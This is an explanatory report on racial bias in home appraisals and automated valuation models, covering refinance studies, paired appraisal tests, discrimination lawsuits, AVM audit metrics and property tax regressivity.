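In *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?* (2022), Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues compared appraisals with estimates from a commercial automated valuation model (AVM) and tested whether those estimates were biased. They studied more than 220,000 refinancings from 2000 to 2007 by New Century, a large subprime lender that went bankrupt. The lender's files included appraisers' names, so the researchers could infer each appraiser's race.

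Ambrose and colleagues found little sign of bias in the raw figures. Among 7,922 appraisers who had valued homes for both white and minority owners, 1.8 percent gave minority owners significantly lower values and 2.4 percent gave them significantly higher ones, about what chance would produce. But after the researchers controlled for ZIP code, year, property type and individual appraiser, appraisals relative to the model were 0.9 percentage points lower for Black owners than for white owners, and 0.7 points lower for Hispanic owners. On a home appraised at $278,000, a Black owner would lose about $2,300 in value and could borrow about $1,800 less.

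Ambrose and colleagues then compared the model's estimates with actual prices for a set of home purchases and found signs that it undervalued the homes of non-white borrowers. Such undervaluation can hide bias in appraisals when they are compared with the model's estimates. Suppose a white-owned house and a Black-owned house would each sell for $200,000, but the model values them at $200,000 and $194,000. If an appraiser values them at $200,000 and $192,000, the Black owner's appraisal is only 1 percent below the model's estimate but 4 percent below the sale price. After correcting the model, they estimated gaps of 3.6 points for Black owners and 2 points for Hispanic owners.

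The correction may be too large, because it treats the purchase price as the home's true value. If Black buyers pay a premium of about 2 percent, a model that correctly predicts the ordinary price will seem to undervalue their homes. That premium could account for more than half of the increase from 0.9 to 3.6 points. The corrected model also keeps any discount already in the sale prices.

Before the correction, white appraisers gave Black owners values 0.8 points lower, and Black appraisers gave them values 0.6 points lower. This suggests that hiring more Black appraisers wouldn't by itself remove the gap. In *Appraisal and Gender*, Conklin, Coulson and colleagues (2026) similarly found that an appraiser's gender mostly made no difference, including to racial gaps.

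The results depended on the methods. An earlier version of the study by Ambrose and colleagues reported no large, systematic differences, according to an abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds borrower race does not affect appraiser valuation*. Ambrose and colleagues later changed how they inferred appraisers' race and stopped limiting the analysis to white and Black appraisers. *How Common Is Appraiser Racial Bias?* (2021), by Pinto and Peter, had also found no systematic evidence of discrimination.

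The refinancing sample included only loans that New Century funded, so it omitted any owner whose low appraisal had stopped the loan. In Philadelphia, Reinvestment Fund (2025) found that lenders were more likely to reject refinance applications because of the property when the owner was Black or lived in a mostly Black neighborhood. Biased appraisals could cause this, but so could accurate appraisals of homes with low market prices.

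Another approach is to compare appraisals of similar homes in different neighborhoods. In the Appraisal Subcommittee's *Hearing on Appraisal Bias in the Residential Real Estate Market* (2023), Howell said she had done this with the FHFA's summary statistics and found considerably higher appraisals in white neighborhoods than in comparable neighborhoods of color. This approach can reveal a discount that appraisals share with sale prices, which would be missed by comparing appraisals with contract prices or AVM estimates. But like the Brookings regression, it can also attribute the effect of a waterfront view to racial bias, and it can't separate the appraiser's contribution to the discount from the buyers'.

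### From an appraisal to a sale price

Most purchase appraisals leave the price unchanged. *Disclosure Dilemmas* (Doerner, Seiler and Suandi, 2025), an FHFA study of flood risk, found that appraisals matched or exceeded the contract price 89.2 percent of the time. In those cases, any discount the buyer applied enters the public record unchanged.

A low appraisal can reduce the price further, because lenders base the loan on the lower of the appraisal and the contract price. Research that Williamson and Palim cite found that buyers and sellers renegotiate more than half the time when the appraisal is slightly low, and up to 80 percent of the time when the shortfall is larger. Jackson found that a low appraisal more than doubled the chance that a lender would refuse the loan.

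Suppose a buyer offers $262,000 for the Birch Street house, but the appraiser ignores six months of rising prices and values it at $252,000. If the seller accepts $252,000, the sale becomes a comparable and its price becomes training data, with no record of the $262,000 offer.

These low appraisals probably explain only a small part of a 15 percent discount, even under the generous assumption that every one brings the sale price down to the appraised value. In white tracts, about 8.8 percent of appraisals are low, typically by 4.8 percent, which would reduce the average price by about 0.4 percent. In Black tracts, 14.5 percent are low, by about 6.5 percent based on Grodzicki and colleagues' estimates, which would reduce the average price by 0.9 percent. The difference is about 0.5 percent, or roughly $1,300 on a $255,000 house. The effect could build up over many years as sales at reduced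 prices are used as comparables in later appraisals, but these studies don't measure that.

A low refinance appraisal enters Fannie Mae's appraisal database even though it doesn't create a new sale price, so a model trained on appraised values could learn from it directly.

### Whether appraisals became fairer after 2021

Goldstein and Squires (2026) argue in *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever* that federal action reduced appraisal bias. They write in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that overvaluation and undervaluation both "declined sharply" in the early 2020s, with a turning point in 2020 or 2021. The federal government created the PAVE Task Force in June 2021, and they credit the improvement to the attention and scrutiny of that period.

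The national figures for low appraisals don't fit this account. According to FHFA's *Underutilization of Appraisal Time Adjustments*, appraisals were below the contract price in 7 to 9 percent of purchases each year from 2013 to 2020. The rate rose to 15 percent in 2021, the year the task force began, and was still 12 percent in 2022, before returning to a more typical level in early 2023.

The housing boom explains this pattern better. Prices rose by as much as 18 percent a year, so comparable sales quickly became outdated and more appraisals fell short of the contract price. For the same reason, fewer appraisals would have exceeded it, which could account for the fall in overvaluation. Low appraisals became less common again as price growth slowed.

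Federal action could still have narrowed the gap between Black and white neighborhoods while low appraisals became more common in both. But the boom would have affected that gap too. Doerner and Susin estimate that the gap is about 2 percentage points when comparable sales need no time adjustment and about 5 points when they need an adjustment of 5 percent. The gap should therefore shrink when price growth slows, even if appraisers don't change how they work. To separate the effect of federal action from that of price growth, researchers would need to compare neighborhoods with similar price growth before and after 2021.

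The Department of Housing and Urban Development disbanded the task force in 2025. If federal scrutiny had reduced bias, the gap among neighborhoods with similar price growth might have widened again after that. More recent data would help test this, but Goldstein and Squires report that the FHFA has published no annual appraisal data for years after 2023. A housing act passed in July 2026 requires a study of whether the government should collect and release such data.

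## What paired tests and individual cases show

In a paired test, two appraisers value the same home, one after meeting a Black apparent owner and the other after meeting a white one. The test is meant to show what value an appraiser would have given the home if its owner had been of another race, which can't be learned from appraisal files.

Fair housing groups have long used paired tests on landlords and lenders. In a rental test, both testers can approach the same landlord, but an appraiser would recognize a house he had just measured. An appraisal test therefore needs two appraisers, and the gap between their values includes ordinary disagreement between appraisers as well as any racial bias, so it takes a large number of tests to separate the two.

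### The Baltimore tests

NCRC, the community-lending coalition, ran seven such tests in the Baltimore area and published the results in October 2022. It recruited four couples, each with one Black and one white partner. For each test it picked two appraisal companies at random, called them on the same day and scheduled the visits as close together as possible. One appraiser met only the Black partner, in a home with no sign of a white resident. The other met only the white partner, after the couple had put away family photos and items such as African art.

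Six of the tests produced two valuations. Those given to the white partners totaled $2,418,000 and those given to the Black partners $2,377,000. The difference of $41,000 averages $6,833 per test, or about 1.7 percent. In two of the tests, the white partners received $350,000 and $553,000, while the Black partners received $310,000 and $507,000. The gaps in those two tests total $86,000, so across the other four, the Black partners' valuations must have been $45,000 higher in total.

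NCRC reported no significance test, but its totals allow a rough one. The results would vary least if those four gaps were all the same size. Even then, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average gap would run from about $36,000 in favor of white owners to about $23,000 in favor of Black owners. The tests are therefore compatible with substantial bias against Black owners, no bias, or some bias against white owners. If gaps vary this much from home to home, researchers would need at least 130 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true average gap of $6,833.

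The same appraiser took part in both tests with large gaps. He gave the Black partner the lower value in one, so NCRC hired him again for another home, where he gave the white partner the higher value. A biased appraiser would do this, but an unbiased one would also have had about an even chance of giving the higher value the second time.

The differences in service were more striking. One appraiser never delivered a report to a Black owner, and another took nearly 11 weeks, while no white owner waited more than 22 days. NCRC rehired the slow appraiser to value a different home, where he met a white owner and delivered his report in 17 days. But someone who has been unusually slow once will probably be faster the next time, whoever the owner is. NCRC would have had to send him to another Black owner as well to tell whether the owner's race affected the delay. According to Consumer Finance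 Monitor, a legal blog, NCRC filed two complaints with the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), one about service and one about values.

NCRC also found that appraisers who met Black partners chose comparable sales 39 percent farther away on average than those who met white partners. But they were hardly more likely to choose homes in areas with a larger Black share of residents than the test home's own area. Appraisers who met a Black partner chose six of the 11 such homes, and those who met a white partner chose five.

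Even a much larger study of this kind would need a different mix of testers. In six of the seven tests, the Black partner was a woman and the white partner a man, so an appraiser's reaction to gender could look like a reaction to race. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) describes the general problem that testers' real characteristics can affect how they behave and how others treat them.

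No larger paired test of appraisers appears to have followed. A vignette experiment would cost less. Researchers would send hundreds of appraisers the same file on an invented home and randomly vary whether the photographs suggest a Black or a white owner. Differences between appraisers would average out, although some might guess the purpose and take more care than usual. No such experiment with home appraisers seems to have been published either.

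### What a paired test leaves out

A paired test isolates how appraisers treat the owner. Suppose two appraisers value the Birch Street house using other sales on the street. One meets a white owner and values it at $255,000. The other meets a Black owner and values it at $250,000. The test reveals the $5,000 gap but not the $45,000 that discrimination by buyers has taken off both values. If both appraisers had valued the house at $255,000, the test would have shown no bias.

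NCRC acknowledges this limit, noting that even if every appraiser were unbiased, homes in communities of color would still be valued lower as long as buyers pay more to live in white neighborhoods.

The Baltimore results provide little evidence about the kind of bias alleged in some of the best-known lawsuits, which involve homes in mostly white neighborhoods. Most of the Baltimore test homes were in areas where at least 75 percent of residents were Black. The only one in a majority-white neighborhood was the home whose Black owner never received a report, so none of the six pairs of values came from such a neighborhood. Location matters because an appraiser who wanted to mark down a Black owner's home in a white neighborhood could use cheaper sales from a Black neighborhood nearby, whereas on Birch Street the nearest sales already include the discount.

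An AVM with no data on the owner would pass every paired test, because it would return the same estimate both times, even if that estimate included a neighborhood discount.

### Why two appraisals of one home can differ

Appraisers can disagree widely without any bias. *United States of America v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2024), a Department of Justice complaint alleging appraisal discrimination, itself states that an appraiser's choice of comparable sales and adjustments can significantly affect the value. For example, one appraiser may take more off for a busy road, or give less credit for a new kitchen, than another.

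Suppose appraisers' values for a home vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The gap between two appraisers would have a standard deviation of about 7 percent, and roughly one pair in six would differ by more than 10 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but the Baltimore tests give some sense of how much appraisers disagree. In four of those tests, the appraisals favored the Black partners by an average of $11,250, and few people would take that as evidence of bias against white owners.

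Homeowners who run their own comparison also usually order a second appraisal only if the first seems too low, so the second tends to be higher regardless of who opens the door. Say appraisers would value a home at $500,000 on average, but the first values it at $450,000. The second will on average be $50,000 higher, even if the same owner opens the door. An owner whose first appraisal is $550,000 has no reason to try again. NCRC avoided this problem by arranging both visits before it knew either value.

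Random disagreement of this size would almost never produce gaps as large as those in the well-known cases, where the disputed value was 26 to 37 percent below the other figure. Such gaps suggest that someone made a serious error, but the cause could be carelessness rather than bias, and the higher figure could be the wrong one. Reporters also favor extreme cases, and among millions of appraisals even rare mistakes will happen many times.

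Large individual gaps are compatible with the small average gaps in refinance records. If one in 20 appraisals of Black-owned homes were 40 percent too low and the rest were unbiased, the average gap would be 2 percent, within the range that Ambrose and colleagues estimated. Fannie Mae's data give some reason to doubt that extreme cases are this common, because white owners in majority-Black neighborhoods received very low appraisals about as often as Black owners did.

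### Four disputed valuations

| Owners | Disputed appraisal | Higher figure | Shortfall | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tate-Austin, Marin City, California | $995,000 | $1,480,000 | 33% | Settled |
| Terry Horton, Cincinnati | $359,000 | $500,000 (lender's estimate) | 28% | Alleged |
| Francesca Cheroutes, Denver | $640,000 | $860,000 | 26% | Alleged; parties open to settlement in August 2026 |
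| Connolly and Mott, Baltimore | $472,000 | $750,000 | 37% | Lender settled; appraiser won |

Paul Austin and Tenisha Tate-Austin got a higher value for their home when a white friend stood in for them at the appraisal. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest in their lawsuit, according to the blog Fair Housing Maryland. The couple settled with the appraiser in 2023, so no court decided whether race had affected the valuation.

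The location makes the gap harder to interpret. Black families settled in Marin City in the 1940s because nearby neighborhoods excluded them, and NCRC points out that an appraiser who relies on sales from unincorporated communities like it can arrive at a much lower value. An appraiser who did this for every owner in Marin City, white or Black, would treat them all the same way, but the values would still carry the effects of segregation.

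Terry Horton, a Black landlord, wanted to borrow against an apartment building in Cincinnati to buy another. InvestigateTV's *Undervalued* (2024) reported that his lender first estimated the building's value at $500,000, but the appraisal came in at $359,000. A comparable property across the street had sold for about $500,000, according to WVXU's *Man files federal complaint alleging racial discrimination in Cincinnati property appraisal* (2023). Horton says the bank and the appraiser refused to correct factual errors in the report. WVXU (2023) also reported that two later appraisals were significantly higher.

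Horton didn't test whether an appraiser would have valued the building differently for a white owner. Factual errors alone could have produced the low value, although bias could explain why nobody corrected them. Horton complained to HUD and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. National Mortgage News' *Black borrower takes appraisal racial bias claims to HUD, CFPB* noted that his tenants were Black too, so an appraiser could have reacted to them as well as to him. In November 2026, WVXU's *Will new federal law help reduce appraisal discrimination?* still described the discrimination as alleged.

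### The case against Rocket Mortgage

Francesca Cheroutes, a Black woman, owns a duplex in a Denver neighborhood that is about 77 percent white. In January 2021 she applied to Rocket Mortgage, a large lender, for a $563,000 loan to refinance it. An appraisal for a Rocket loan less than a year earlier had valued the duplex at $860,000. A new appraiser, Maksym Mykhailyna, valued it at $640,000, even though home prices in Denver were rising. The lower value meant that the loan she wanted was 88 percent of the duplex's appraised value instead of 65 percent.

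The Justice Department alleges that Mykhailyna's valuation was below the sale prices of all six comparable duplexes within a mile. It says he used only one of them and relied instead on sales farther away, in neighborhoods with more Black residents. It also alleges that he took a markedly different approach a month earlier, when he valued a white owner's property in Cheroutes's neighborhood. Because the same appraiser valued both properties, this comparison avoids the disagreement between appraisers that complicates a paired test. The two properties could still differ in ways that justified different methods.

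If the allegations are true, the appraiser applied a discount from Black neighborhoods to a home in a white one. A model that chose comparable sales by distance and physical features, without data on the owner, would be less likely to make this particular mistake.

Cheroutes told Rocket that she believed the appraisal was discriminatory. The complaint alleges that Rocket insisted on using it and canceled her application when she kept objecting. Rocket calls the case baseless and, according to RISMedia, says it twice offered her a chance to challenge the appraisal. The company also argues that federal law requires lenders to keep at arm's length from appraisers (National Mortgage Professional, *DOJ Sues Rocket Mortgage, Appraisal Companies*, 2024). Rocket's defense concerns who is responsible for an appraisal, so it could succeed even if Mykhailyna did discriminate.

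HUD investigated and found reasonable cause to believe that discrimination had occurred, though this is not a court finding. In September 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Judge allows Rocket Mortgage appraisal bias suit to move forward* (2025). At that stage a judge considers whether the allegations, if true, would break the law.

Colorado's appraisal board revoked Mykhailyna's license the same year and fined him $97,500, as Baynes (2026) reported in *Rocket and DOJ may be poised to settle appraisal bias suit*. The board found that his company had used unlicensed people abroad to complete appraisals and then added the signatures of licensed appraisers, often without their knowledge. These findings make his work less trustworthy in general, but don't show that he undervalued the duplex because of race.

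In August 2026 the two sides told the court there was a "reasonable prospect" of settling all or part of the case. They did not suggest that a deal was imminent, according to Martinez (2026) in *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case*. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

### The ruling in Connolly and Mott's case

Nathan Connolly and Shani Mott, a Black couple, bought their Baltimore home for $450,000 in 2017 and later improved it. In 2021 they applied to refinance with the lender loanDepot. The appraiser, Shane Lanham, valued the home at $472,000, 5 percent more than they had paid, and loanDepot turned them down. Seven months later they removed signs that a Black family lived there and had a white colleague meet another appraiser, who valued the home at $750,000.

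Rising prices can explain only a small part of this gap. Even if prices had been rising 20 percent a year, Lanham's figure would have grown to only about $525,000 in seven months. Lanham said his valuation was fair and followed professional standards, and that the home's location on a busy road was an important factor. The neighborhood was mostly white, and the home was next to the only part with a significant Black population.

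Judge Stephanie Gallagher ruled for Lanham in July 2025 without a trial. She held that the couple needed an appraisal expert to show that Lanham's stated reasons were a cover for discrimination, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge dismisses high-profile case involving allegations of racial discrimination in appraisals* (2025). Their expert, Junia Howell, is a sociologist who has proposed replacing the comparable-sales method, and the judge excluded parts of her testimony because she is not an appraiser. The defense's experts included Tobias Peter, who, like Howell, has taken part in the research dispute over racial discounts (Expert Witness Profiler, *Sociology Expert is not Qualified to Offer opinions*, 2025).

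The ruling means the couple lacked evidence from which a jury could reasonably find discrimination. It doesn't establish that $472,000 was the right value, or that race played no part in it. The judge also dismissed Lanham's defamation claim against the couple, finding no evidence that they had intentionally made false statements.

LoanDepot had settled with the couple in early 2024. Settlements like this one are weak evidence of discrimination because defending a lawsuit is expensive. Peck, who runs a company that insures appraisers, reported in *Appraiser Vindicated* that Lanham used up $100,000 of insurance coverage and raised another $65,000 from supporters. The couple's lawyers had billed $3.15 million. In *Case Dismissed*, Peck counted more than half a dozen discrimination suits against appraisers over four years. Several defendants settled for high five-figure or low six-figure sums,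 which may be less than winning would have cost. An Ohio appraiser also won in court in 2025.

Howell had also analyzed hundreds of Lanham's other appraisals. The judge accepted that Lanham tended to value homes in entirely white neighborhoods above comparable homes in entirely non-white ones. But she held that this pattern wasn't enough to show that he was doing more than reporting the market. An unbiased appraiser or an AVM would produce the same pattern if buyers paid less for homes in Black neighborhoods.

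## What audits of valuation models have measured

An AVM can value every home in a city on the same day, so auditors can test it on thousands of sales instead of the handful of homes in a paired test. Nearly all of these audits compare estimates with sale prices, so they can't reveal a discount that is present in both. They can show whether a model is less reliable in Black neighborhoods or overvalues cheap homes, errors that cost owners money even where discrimination hasn't affected prices.

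### How auditors score a model

Suppose an auditor has five sales to work with.

| Home | Sale price | Estimate | Sales ratio | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.20 | 20% |
| B | $200,000 | $210,000 | 1.05 | 5% |
| C | $300,000 | $300,000 | 1.00 | 0% |
| D | $400,000 | $380,000 | 0.95 | 5% |
| E | $500,000 | $460,000 | 0.92 | 8% |

The median sales ratio is the middle one, 1.00. If the median were 0.95 in Black neighborhoods and 1.00 in white ones, the model would be undervaluing the typical home in Black neighborhoods relative to its price. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A neighborhood with ratios of 0.80, 1.00 and 1.20 also has a median of 1.00, although two of its three estimates miss the sale price by 20 percent.

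The absolute percentage error detects this because it ignores direction. It is the size of the gap between the estimate and the price, divided by the price. For the five homes, the mean is 7.6 percent and the median is 5 percent. Auditors also count the share of estimates within 10 percent of the price, which here is four of five, or 80 percent. Brown and Engler (2023) report in *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* that the ratings agency Fitch found that seven vendors' models met this standard for at least 95 percent of the homes in a test set.

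Tax assessors care more about whether a model treats homes consistently. They measure spread with the coefficient of dispersion, for which Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, give this formula:

Coefficient of dispersion = 100 × the average of |*r* − *m*| ÷ *m*

Here *r* is a home's sales ratio and *m* is the median ratio. The result for the five homes is 7.6, which matches the mean percentage error only because the median is 1.00. If the model lowered every estimate by 10 percent, the mean error would rise to 11 percent and the coefficient of dispersion would stay at 7.6. The coefficient therefore suits property taxes, because lowering every assessment by the same percentage doesn't change anyone's share of the bill.

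In the example, the cheapest home has the highest ratio and the most expensive has the lowest. Assessors call this pattern regressive, because owners of cheap homes pay a larger percentage of their homes' value in tax. One measure of it, the price-related differential, is the average ratio divided by the ratio of total estimates to total prices. The average ratio is 1.024, and $1,470,000 in estimates divided by $1,500,000 in prices is 0.98, so the differential is about 1.04. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, treat a differential above 1.03 as regressive.

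They also use a regression, log(*r*) = *a* + *b* × log(price), in which a negative *b* means that ratios fall as prices rise. For the five homes *b* is about −0.16, so the ratio falls by about 11 percent when the price doubles.

Chance can make a model look regressive on these measures. Say two identical houses are each worth $200,000, but one seller bargains badly and gets $190,000 while the other gets $210,000. A model that values both at $200,000 has a ratio of 1.05 for the cheaper sale and 0.95 for the more expensive one, even though it valued both houses correctly.

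A model's measured error also depends on when the estimate is made. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) note in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* that in March 2022 Zillow claimed a median error of 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 6.9 percent for other homes. Once a home is listed, Zillow's model can use the seller's asking price. Brown and Engler want vendors to test only estimates made before listing. Those tests would better show how accurate a model is for owners who refinance, since they have no asking price. Veros's low error in Chicago came from estimates made immediately before each sale, so if its model used asking prices, it may be less accurate for refinancing.

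Many vendors also report a forecast standard deviation, which shows how confident they are in each estimate. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Equity in Mortgage Finance*, Neal, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a $200,000 estimate with a forecast standard deviation of 5 percent, which means there is a 68 percent chance that the home's market value is between $190,000 and $210,000. A narrow range means that the model predicts market value well, whether or not that value includes a discount.

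### Larger percentage errors in Black neighborhoods

The Urban Institute, a nonprofit research organization, published an early racial audit of AVMs in December 2020. It compared estimates with sale prices in majority-Black and majority-white census tracts in and around Atlanta, Memphis and Washington. The audit found no systematic evidence that estimates were below sale prices in either group, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Exhaustive study yielded no racial or ethnic bias, officials assert*. But the percentage error was about twice as large in majority-Black neighborhoods as in majority-white ones, and Brown and Engler add that the error fluctuated more over time in majority-Black neighborhoods.

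The average error was larger in white neighborhoods when measured in dollars, but larger in Black neighborhoods as a percentage of the sale price. *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021) attributed this difference to lower sale prices in Black neighborhoods. DS News repeated the paper's example of two estimates that are each $15,000 too low. The error is 13 percent of the price for a home that sells for $115,000 and 3.6 percent for one that sells for $415,000.

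The percentage is the better measure of how much an error hurts a buyer with little money. If a lender will lend 80 percent of the estimate, each buyer must find another $12,000 in cash to make up for the low estimate. That raises the down payment on the cheaper home by 52 percent, from $23,000 to $35,000, and the down payment on the other home by 14 percent, from $83,000 to $95,000.

According to The MReport's account of the 2020 study, low prices significantly increased the percentage error in all three cities. Estimates also tended to be more accurate where homes were alike, few sales were distressed and incomes were higher. But a neighborhood's majority race still predicted the size of the percentage error even after the researchers controlled for differences in the properties, neighborhood conditions and turnover.

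The homes' condition could account for some of what remained. Brown and Engler cite evidence that condition varies more in communities of color, and a model without data on condition would make larger errors there. Discrimination could also contribute by lowering the price that the error is divided by to get a percentage. If a model misses by $15,000 on both streets, the error is 5 percent of a $300,000 price on Ash Street and 5.9 percent of a $255,000 price on Birch Street. But this effect is small, since with equal dollar errors, discrimination would have to halve prices to double the percentage error.

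*Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022), a follow-up study from the Urban Institute, covered Atlanta and Memphis and used data from Cape Analytics. It suggested that racial disparities could come from missing data, the inputs or the modeling techniques. The researchers acknowledged research that found smaller biases in AVMs than in appraisals, but National Mortgage News described them as more cautious than Veros about using AVMs to promote fairness. In related work on Atlanta, *To Err Is Automated*, by Neal, Perry and Zhu, found that the error was 5.7 percentage points larger in historically redlined areas. Redlining could have caused this by discouraging repairs, but those areas may also have had older and more varied homes to begin with.

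Veros found no racial gap in Chicago, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the Urban Institute's results. Veros tested a different model in a different city, and compared ZIP codes, which are usually larger than census tracts and can hide differences between the neighborhoods inside them. HouseCanary criticized the Urban Institute's research too, though Brown and Engler still considered it the best public analysis available in 2023.

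Larger errors in both directions are less harmful than systematic undervaluation, but they still lead some owners to borrow too little and others too much. Neal and colleagues warn that equalizing errors can reduce accuracy when homes in one group are harder to value. They suggest that separate models for Black and white neighborhoods could improve both accuracy and fairness, but point out that a lender would then use race to choose the model.

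### An audit without sale prices

*Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) audits six types of model trained on data for 232,057 homes in San Antonio to predict the percentage change in each home's value from one year to the next. On most measures, the recorded changes differed little between groups of neighborhoods, but how much the predictions differed depended on the model and on how the researchers defined the groups.

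This suggests that a model can introduce a gap that isn't in its labels. One model relied heavily on neighborhood unemployment and the share of homes occupied by renters, both related to race. The comparison between white and Black neighborhoods is less certain than the size of the dataset implies, because only 5,893 of the homes were in majority-Black tracts.

The audit reveals little about bias in sale prices because its labels were the county appraisal district's estimates of value. Texas doesn't require public disclosure of sale prices. Even with sale prices, a steady discount would cancel out when the yearly change in price is calculated, as it does in time adjustments to comparable sales.

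### Higher property taxes on Black and Hispanic owners

For a property tax, the harmful error is a valuation that is too high. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) compared residents of the same taxing jurisdiction who faced the same tax rate, and found that Black and Hispanic residents bore a tax burden 10 to 13 percent higher for the same public services. The Minneapolis Fed, describing an earlier version of the study, put the extra cost at $300 to $390 a year on average.

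Just over half of the gap arose between neighborhoods. Avenancio-León and Howard found that assessments respond less to neighborhood characteristics than market prices do. For example, an assessor who records the size and age of the houses on Ash Street and Birch Street but nothing about their location might value both at $277,500, the average of their sale prices. The sales ratio would then be 1.09 for the Birch Street house and 0.93 for the Ash Street house. At a tax rate of 1.5 percent, both owners would pay about $4,163, which is 1.63 percent of the sale price on Birch Street and 1.39 percent on Ash Street.

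Smith and colleagues studied 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. In 98 percent of those counties, assessments were regressive, meaning they overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Luck in bargaining could explain some of this, and so could missing information. Buyers tour a home and have it inspected, while assessors often know only its basic features and value it closer to the local average. Most of these assessments probably didn't come from AVMs, since only 16 percent of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used them.

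Smith and colleagues then tested whether better data would help. In 2,059 counties, they trained one model on three features of each home and another on those three plus up to 12 more. Both models also used the date of sale. Accuracy and regressivity both changed significantly in 908 counties, and in 907 of those the model with more features was more accurate and less regressive. They next added neighborhood data from the Census Bureau, such as income and education but not race, to existing assessments in 1,619 counties. Of the 238 counties with significant changes, 229 improved on both measures.

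The added Census data lowered average assessments in areas where more than about 30 percent of residents were Black and tended to raise them elsewhere. Smith and colleagues had no data on individual owners' race, so they couldn't tell whether the owners who benefited were Black. To check whether the results depended on which homes sold, they reweighted the sales in ten counties to represent all homes, and only one estimate changed direction.

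These results seem to conflict with the trade-off that Neal and colleagues describe because the two groups define fairness differently. Neal and colleagues want errors of equal size in Black and white neighborhoods, while Smith and colleagues want assessments to be the same percentage of price for cheap and expensive homes. A model that matched every price would meet Smith and colleagues' definition.

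More accurate assessments can make a property tax more regressive. In Cook County between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals usually lower assessments. Even if every successful appeal corrected a real error, the remaining errors would fall more heavily on cheap homes.

### Training a model to be less regressive

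Cook County's model was still regressive in the 2026 audit by Acevedo Villena and colleagues, two of whom work for the county assessor. They trained the same type of model on the same data in two new ways. Normally the model minimizes its average squared error in the logarithm of price. Their "Direct" method also penalizes any tendency for errors to rise or fall with price:

Quantity to minimize = average squared error + λ × [covariance of error and log price]²

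The covariance is zero when errors show no overall linear trend with log price, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The "Surrogate" method instead gives more weight to errors on the cheapest and most expensive homes.

Acevedo Villena and colleagues used 382,897 sales from 2016 to 2024 and another 26,641 from 2025. They measured regressivity mainly with price-related bias, which is roughly the proportional change in the sales ratio when a home's value doubles. One version of the Surrogate method shrank this bias from −0.088 to −0.045 on held-out sales, and from −0.103 to −0.062 on 2025 sales. On the held-out sales, this means the ratio fell by about 4.5 percent instead of 9 percent with each doubling of home value.

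The estimates explained as much of the variation in dollar prices as before, but the typical error in log price rose by 3.1 percent on held-out sales and 1.7 percent on 2025 sales. Both methods also reduced regressivity in eight other counties. The assessor's office has added the Direct method to its public code as an option, though these figures come from a separate research version, not from actual tax bills. Stretching a model's estimates away from the middle after training worked about as well as moderate versions of the Direct method, so an assessor who can't retrain a model could still get much of the benefit.

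Because the correction targets price rather than race, it would help Black owners to the extent that they own cheaper homes, but it would do nothing for a Black owner whose expensive home the county overvalued.

### Why matching biased prices can lower an unfair tax

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that racial bias may lower sale prices, but argue that moving assessments toward those prices would still make taxes fairer. Otherwise, owners in Black neighborhoods face a "double penalty", paying a higher tax rate while they own their homes and getting less when they sell.

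In the Birch Street example, the county collects $8,325 from the two houses whether it assesses them at their average price or at their own sale prices. With sale prices, the Birch Street owner pays $3,825, about $338 a year less than with the average, and the Ash Street owner pays $4,500. Both then pay 1.5 percent of what their homes would sell for. The $277,500 assessment was closer than the Birch Street sale price to the discrimination-free value of $300,000, but its only effect on the Birch Street owner was a higher tax bill.

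If a lender used the same correction, it would reduce how much she could borrow. Brown and Engler list tax assessments among the data that AVMs use, so assessments can reach lenders indirectly. A vendor should therefore check that its estimates don't fall when assessed values are cut to correct a tax but sale prices haven't changed.

Lower assessments don't remove the discount from sale prices either. Smith and colleagues say the problem can't be fully solved while buyers and others in the market continue to undervalue homes in Black neighborhoods.

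### When estimates influence prices

Audits treat the sale price as independent of the estimate, but sellers and buyers can look up an estimate before they agree on a price. Zillow publishes its estimates, called Zestimates, for about 104 million homes. Fu and colleagues collected the Zestimates of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021.

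Fu and colleagues used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019 to test whether Zestimates influence asking prices. A correlation between the two wouldn't prove influence, because an attractive house should have both a high Zestimate and a high asking price. But each update abruptly changed the Zestimates of many homes, and buyers were unlikely to change their tastes in the same way at the same moment. A 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the asking price by 0.73 percent, or by 0.58 percent when the researchers used only listings within about a month of an update.

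Among homes with the same asking price, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08 percent. This is only part of the effect, because it leaves out any influence through the asking price. Brown and Engler cite a separate unpublished study of the same cities that found an effect of 0.15 percent on sale prices.

Publishing a model's estimate can make the model look more accurate than it is, because the estimate can pull the sale price it is tested against closer to it. Suppose a house would sell for $260,000 if nobody saw an estimate, but a website values it at $250,000. The owner lowers her asking price, and the house sells for $257,000. The recorded error is 2.7 percent, but it would have been 3.8 percent without the published estimate.

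The new price can then affect later estimates. Fu and colleagues found that Zillow quickly updated the Zestimates of a home and others like it after a listing or sale. That could in theory spread an error through a neighborhood, but in their simulations errors faded. Each step passed on only part of the error, and averaging over many comparable homes let high and low errors cancel out. They checked this against the disruption to local markets after the United States declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020. Prices became unusually high in some ZIP codes and unusually low in others, but the gaps disappeared within a few months.

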